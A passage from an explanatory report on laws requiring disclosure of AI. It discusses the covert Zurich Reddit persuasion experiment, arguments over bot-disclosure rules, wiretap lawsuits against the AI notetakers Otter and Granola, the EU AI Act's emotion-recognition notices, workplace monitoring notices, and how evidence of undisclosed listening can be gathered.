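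The draft also noted that forum users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. They were a fairly demanding audience, since many of them enjoy picking apart weak arguments, but nobody had asked them to look for bots. Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts, but the operation still ran for four months. The moderators learned of it from the researchers in March 2025.

The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum in late April. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher and planned stricter reviews of such studies. The researchers decided not to publish the paper.

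None of the American laws described above would clearly have required these accounts to disclose that they were AI, because the accounts were not selling anything, trying to influence an election or acting as companions. Article 50(1) did not yet apply, and if the study were repeated today, it would be hard to tell whether the article covered it, for two reasons. First, the Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of a study on whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. But the Zurich team used general-purpose commercial models, not systems developed solely for the study. Second, the team said that a researcher had reviewed each comment before it was posted. If that counted as proper human review, users might not have been interacting directly with AI.

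### Arguments over a duty to disclose

The main argument for disclosure is that people can't decide how far to trust a speaker without knowing what it is. They may tell a machine things they meant only for a person, or follow advice because they think it comes from a professional. Disclosure is also easy for an honest operator, since it takes only one sentence at the start of a call. The California committee accepts that scammers would probably not comply, but argues that notices from other operators would teach the public, especially older people, how common bots have become.

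That lesson can backfire. Suppose AI makes 40 of every 100 sales calls, and 35 of those 40 identify themselves. Only five of the 65 calls without a notice come from AI, so a customer who hears no notice is right to think the caller is probably human. But those five calls come from the operators most willing to deceive. The more reliably honest companies comply, the more easily a dishonest company can pass off its AI as human by leaving out the notice. Similarly, an unlit recording light is most reassuring to people who have learned to trust it.

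Dishonest operators are also hard to reach through the companies that sell AI. A provider can build a notice into its phone agent, but anyone with some skill can download a model and build an agent without the notice. That person becomes the provider under the EU's law, and an authority has to identify them before it can fine them.

Other critics object to making honest operators disclose every bot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that AB 410 would violate the First Amendment because people write and program chatbots, and a general duty to disclose would compel their speech. The committee replied that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, and that a model trained on data is further removed from its programmer's expression than a script is. It conceded that the line is hard to draw when someone has carefully shaped a bot to express their views.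 The group Oakland Privacy wanted the law to stay focused on harmful deception. It pointed out that whistleblowers depend on anonymity and may one day use bots, and that one of its members had built a bot that announced when local councils would discuss surveillance technology.

Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports advocates' complaint that SB 243's reasonable-person test is vague and invites disputes over whether anyone would have been misled. An operator can leave out the notice and argue that its chatbot is obviously artificial. A rule like New York's prevents this by requiring a notice in every case it covers, but people soon stop reading notices that appear everywhere. The Commission warns about this "banner blindness" and advises providers to match the notice to the risk.

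Legislators could make compliance easier to check by requiring independent tests. An earlier draft of SB 243 required companion chatbot operators to undergo third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Injured users can still sue, but they first have to find out that they were talking to a machine.

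## Laws on undisclosed AI listening and watching

An AI system that only listens or watches usually falls outside Article 50(1). Wiretap laws may still require consent, and other laws require notice for certain kinds of analysis or for monitoring at work. Much of the recent litigation concerns AI notetakers, which transcribe and summarise meetings.

### Notetakers that join the call and notetakers that don't

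Otter.ai's notetaker joins a video meeting as a participant. The meeting service, such as Zoom or Google Meet, has to send it the meeting's audio, so the service connects the notetaker and lists it as an attendee. Everyone can see the listing, but it doesn't show what Otter will do with their words.

Granola, a rival product, captures sound on the user's own computer. The meeting app decodes the other people's voices and sends them to the computer's speakers. Granola copies this sound on its way to the speakers, adds the user's voice from the microphone and transcribes both. Nothing extra connects to the meeting, and the meeting service sends the same data to the same computers as it would without Granola, so the other participants can't detect it from the list of attendees or their own network traffic. They also couldn't detect a phone recording beside the user's speaker.

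The traces are all on the user's side, where the other participants cannot access them. The user's computer may show a microphone icon, the router may record a connection to the transcription service, and an employer may find the program in the list of running processes.

Granola's *For Enterprise admins* describes two notices that a user or administrator can turn on. One is a message posted in the meeting chat when the call starts, and the other is a watermark on the user's video while Granola is transcribing. Seeing either notice is good evidence that Granola is running, but not seeing one is almost no evidence that it isn't, because the notices may be turned off and people who dial in by phone can't see them.

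Chris Pedregal, Granola's chief executive, accepts that other people don't know about the software by default. In Platformer's *This AI notetaker won't sell surveillance to your boss*, he said the company chose this design so that Granola would work in any meeting, online or in person, not to hide it. He said Granola would ask everyone for consent if it could, but the meeting services give other companies no way to do so.

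Google's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026) announced a setting that makes participants agree before Google Meet takes notes, records or transcribes. The setting is off by default, and it can't stop a separate program on someone's computer from recording the sound.

### Whose consent counts

The federal Wiretap Act generally lets someone intercept a conversation if one party to it consents. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and roughly ten other states have similar rules.

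Suppose Anna turns on a notetaker in a meeting with four other people and doesn't tell them. Her own consent is usually enough under federal law, but California law also requires the other four to agree. The state's minimum damages are $5,000 per violation, even without proof of actual harm, according to the National Law Review. If a court counted each of the four people as a separate violation, one meeting would cost $20,000 and a year of weekly meetings more than $1 million.

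One-party consent also assumes that the consenting person is part of the conversation. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) warns that Otter can join every meeting in a user's calendar, including those the user has declined. If the notetaker attends a meeting and the user doesn't, it is hard to see whose consent would make the recording lawful.

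The maker of Anna's notetaker may also receive the conversation. Section 631 of California's Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits outsiders from intercepting a conversation, but it doesn't treat a party to the conversation as an eavesdropper. It therefore matters whether the maker is an outsider or merely supplies Anna's tool. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes two tests that courts use to decide this. Under the "extension" test, the maker is not an outsider if its product merely extends what a party could do alone, as a tape recorder does. Under the "capability" test, the maker is an outsider if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes. The table applies both tests to three imaginary notetakers.

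| What the maker does with the conversation | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Receives nothing, because the software runs entirely on the user's computer | Tool | Tool |
| Stores the transcript for the user and doesn't use it otherwise, though it could | Probably a tool | Probably an outsider |
| Also trains its own models on the transcript | Probably an outsider | Outsider |

The choice of test affects what a verifier has to find out. A verifier can often tell from a company's contracts and product design what it could do with a conversation, but records of what it actually did may exist only in its internal systems.

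Federal judges in California have applied the capability test to AI that handles phone calls. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a claim against the maker of a voice assistant that takes orders for Domino's. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) describes a similar ruling on Google's call-centre AI. Google had argued that it only supplied a tool and did not train its model on the calls.

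Plaintiffs using Section 631 may also have to show that the outsider read the message in transit, not afterwards. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature* (2026) reports that a customer of the clothing retailer Beyond Yoga lost a case over its website's chat box because she had no evidence that anyone had read her messages in transit. Recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent is a separate claim under Section 632.

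### The case against Otter.ai

Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting on February 24, 2025, in which another participant used Otter's notetaker. The complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), filed that August, alleges that nobody obtained Brewer's consent and that Brewer had no reason to suspect Otter itself would keep the conversation and use it to train its models.

According to the complaint, Otter's notetaker asks the host for permission if the host has no Otter account, but it doesn't ask the other participants. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting service, the notetaker may join without asking anyone. Otter can email participants beforehand to tell them, but this option is off by default. Only the host can disable the notetaker during the meeting, whereas a rival, Read.ai, lets any participant stop the recording.

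These are allegations, but some of them rest on Otter's own documents. The complaint quotes a privacy policy in which Otter says it trains its AI on recordings stripped of identifying details and on transcripts that may contain personal information. In the policy, Otter asks users to make sure they have permission from the other people. Participants can therefore see from a visible notetaker that they are being transcribed without learning that the company will use the transcript to train its AI.

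Four lawsuits filed against Otter in August and September 2025 became a single case. Otter argued that it isn't an outside eavesdropper because it only provides a service at the direction of the user or host, and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. At a hearing in early August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee said she was "not persuaded" by the injury argument (Miller, 2026, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*).

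Lee ruled within two weeks. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that Lee allowed the main claims to proceed under the federal Wiretap Act, California's wiretap law and an Illinois law on biometric data. Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) notes that some plaintiffs had not explained why they could reasonably expect their conversations to be private.

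Otter's use of the data was central to the ruling on California's law. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the complaint plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models. This allegation was enough for the plaintiffs to argue that Otter was an eavesdropper, not just the host's service provider.

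At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lee has not found that Otter recorded anybody unlawfully, and Otter can still dispute the facts. The ruling may still influence other cases. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, sees it as an early sign of how courts might treat similar claims against the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok.

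### Granola's hidden notetaker and Heartland's phone calls

The proposed class action *Chamberlain v. Granola* began on July 30, 2026, in the same federal court. The complaint alleges that Granola deliberately built a product that can transcribe people without their knowledge and advertised that ability. It quotes Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." It also alleges that on some plans, Granola trains its models on anonymised meeting data unless the user opts out, which participants without an account can't do.

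Barnes & Thornburg points out that Granola has a weaker argument about notice than Otter. Otter can argue that people saw its notetaker and accepted it by staying in the meeting. Granola can't argue this unless the user had turned on a notice or told the other participants. But Granola says it doesn't save audio, which could matter to the dispute over what it recorded. It keeps the transcript, so a search for sound files would miss most of the private information.

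The federal claim is harder to win because the Granola user consented. The plaintiff relies on an exception for interceptions made to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). But the federal appeals court that covers California requires a purpose other than the interception itself, and most of the wrongs in the complaint consist of the recording. If the claim fails, the plaintiff, a Florida resident, would have only state law and would find it harder to represent people across the country.

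*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) still described only the complaint on October 22 and reported no ruling on whether it could proceed.

A federal court in Illinois took a more favourable view of AI listening on January 13, 2026, in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*. The plaintiff had phoned her dentist's office. Heartland, which handled the office's calls, used another company's AI to analyse them, allegedly without telling her. Cahoy, a lawyer who defends companies in class actions, explains that the Wiretap Act exempts providers of electronic communication services when they intercept calls in the ordinary course of their business. The court found that the exemption applied because analysing calls was central to the AI company's service. It also held that Heartland was not liable for using the service.

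The Illinois ruling differs from the Otter ruling mainly in how it treats a company's use of people's conversations to improve its AI. Lee thought this use could make Otter an outsider with its own purposes, while the Illinois court considered it at least incidental to providing the service. But the rulings don't directly contradict each other. The Illinois court applied only the federal exemption, and both sides had agreed that the AI tool was an electronic communication service. The court left open whether Heartland was a party to the call. Its decision also doesn't bind courts in California, where everyone may have to consent even if federal law allows the interception.

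### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in the EU

Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to tell people when the system performs emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. Emotion recognition means inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Biometric categorisation means using such data to sort people into groups, for instance by age. The duty has applied since August 2026 and carries the same maximum fines as Article 50(1).

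According to the European Commission, Article 50(3) requires the deployer to tell people that the system is operating, but not why. The requirement applies whether the system analyses people live or from recordings later. Live analysis is easier to announce, because a shop can put a sign at the door. If the shop decides in December to analyse its camera footage from June, a new sign won't reach customers who haven't come back.

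| Use | Does Article 50(3) require a notice? |
|---|---|
| A call centre infers from customers' voices whether they are angry | Yes |
| A shop estimates visitors' ages from their faces to study its customers | Yes |
| A call centre infers employees' moods from their voices to judge their performance | The Act bans this use, so a notice would not make it lawful |
| A camera infers people's religion or sexual orientation from their faces | The Act bans this too |
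| Software infers customers' moods from the text of their emails | No, because ordinary text isn't biometric data |
| A car detects that its driver is tired | No, because the Act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion |
| A notetaker writes down what people said | No, unless it also infers emotions or categories from their voices |

The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. A system covered by an exception still needs a notice under Article 50(3).

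Article 50(3) has an exception for crime-fighting systems similar to the one in Article 50(1). The definition of biometric categorisation also excludes features that are a minor but technically necessary part of another service, such as an online shop's tool that measures a customer's face to show how a pair of glasses would look. The Act's duties for deployers do not cover purely personal use.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally requires an organisation that collects personal data to tell people why it is doing so, on what legal basis and who will receive the data. Without this information, a sign that reads "Emotion recognition in use" might satisfy Article 50(3) but would not by itself satisfy the GDPR. A notice also doesn't give the organisation a legal basis for the analysis. If the data reveal someone's health or identify them by their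 biometric features, the organisation may need that person's explicit consent.

### Notices of monitoring at work

Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor employees' phone calls, emails or internet use to tell new employees in writing, get their acknowledgment, and post the notice where employees can see it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one.

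The notice has to warn employees that monitoring may happen at any time and by any lawful means. It doesn't have to mention AI or give the dates of the monitoring. An employee who signed it in 2022 may therefore receive no new notice under this law if the employer later starts using a language model to read every message. The law also exempts processes that manage the general flow of email or calls, such as spam filters, if they don't target a particular person and are used only to maintain or protect the system.

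Newer rules on AI at work mostly concern decisions about employees.

- **Illinois:** since January 1, 2026, employers have had to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal.
- **California:** from January 1, 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give notice before they use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including employees. This applies only if the technology replaces human judgment or nearly does.
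- **European Union:** employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. For most such systems, the duty starts in December 2027.

Under the American rules, an employer could have AI summarise employees' conversations every day and not have to give any AI-specific notice until it used the summaries in a decision. In California, it might not have to give notice even then if a manager read the summaries and made the decision independently. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a broader Californian bill on automated decisions at work, in October 2025.

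Notetakers could also make it easier for employers to monitor meetings. Pedregal told Platformer that chief executives regularly ask Granola for access to all their employees' transcripts, and that Granola refuses. This is the company's own policy, which it could change. A New York employer's old notice might already cover some of the resulting monitoring.

### Silent observation that no disclosure duty reaches

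Outside the states that require every party's consent, a participant can often transcribe a call secretly without breaking wiretap law. Under the general federal rule, their own consent is enough unless they transcribe the call in order to commit a separate crime or tort. Their legal position is strongest if the software runs entirely on their computer, because a court would not have to decide the role of a second listener.

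Private individuals are also largely outside the EU's disclosure rules. In the Platformer interview, Casey Newton mentions a Wall Street Journal story about a startup founder who records first dates with Granola and has Claude analyse them. If someone did this in Europe for purely personal reasons, Article 50(3) would not require them to tell the other person, and in most cases neither would the GDPR. National laws against secret recording might still apply.

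Wiretap laws protect communications, so they generally don't cover pictures without sound. If camera glasses photograph a street every few seconds and send the images to an AI, these laws might not require anyone to notify the people photographed, even if the recording light stays off. They also might not require notice for a room sensor that uses sound to count people without capturing what they say.

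Companies can also analyse messages they already hold. Suppose an American retailer runs AI over last year's customer emails to predict who will complain. Nobody is reading the emails in transit, so a wiretap claim based on interception would probably fail. State privacy laws may require the retailer to publish a policy stating its general purposes for using personal data, but a customer is unlikely to learn from it that AI has read a particular email. In Europe, the GDPR would require more specific information, although Article 50(3) of the AI Act would not apply to text.

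Even a required notice may not mention the AI. In a separate lawsuit that Bleicher and Landis describe, a woman alleges that she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and was told the call would be recorded. She says she had no reason to know that an AI company, SoundHound, was receiving her words and keeping them to improve its models. A court has yet to decide whether the notice was enough.

### Proving that a system was listening

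People who need evidence of undisclosed listening usually don't control the systems that hold it. In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs alleged that Google had turned on Gemini, its AI assistant, in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. A judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information Gemini had actually accessed, or explained how this had harmed them. They have since amended it. Google's records might show what Gemini read, but plaintiffs generally get access to a company's internal records only after a judge allows their case to proceed.

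Brewer could name a date and a meeting because Otter's notetaker was visible, but someone Granola had silently transcribed might not know which meeting to complain about.

Product settings are the easiest evidence for an outsider to get. Brewer's complaint includes a screenshot showing Otter's advance notice switched off by default, and links to Otter's help pages. This is good evidence of what the product does under its default settings, but not of which settings the user had chosen for a particular meeting, which the account's history might show. Companies revise their help pages, so an investigator should save dated copies and give their hashes to someone independent.

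Network records can help establish when the software was listening. If a meeting runs from 10:00 to 10:30, a steady upload from the user's laptop to the notetaker's servers during that time suggests live transcription, while a single upload at 10:31 suggests that the software saved the sound and sent it afterwards. The difference could decide whether anyone intercepted the conversation in transit. The investigator has to separate the traffic by destination, because the meeting app also uploads sound throughout the meeting. A notetaker that did all its work on the laptop might produce neither pattern.

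The maker's logs could show when each sentence reached its servers, who opened the transcript and whether a training dataset included it. If a log contains no entry for the meeting, that is weak evidence unless someone has tested whether the log is complete. The AI Act's logging duties don't apply yet, so an authority may find that a system covered by Article 50(3) has kept no logs.

A participant can also create evidence by saying an unusual phrase during the meeting, such as the name of an invented client. If the phrase later appears in a summary, or in the data the company releases at the participant's request, somebody or something must have recorded or written down that part of the conversation. If it never appears, the company may have deleted the transcript or stored it only under the user's account, where a search for the participant's name might miss it.
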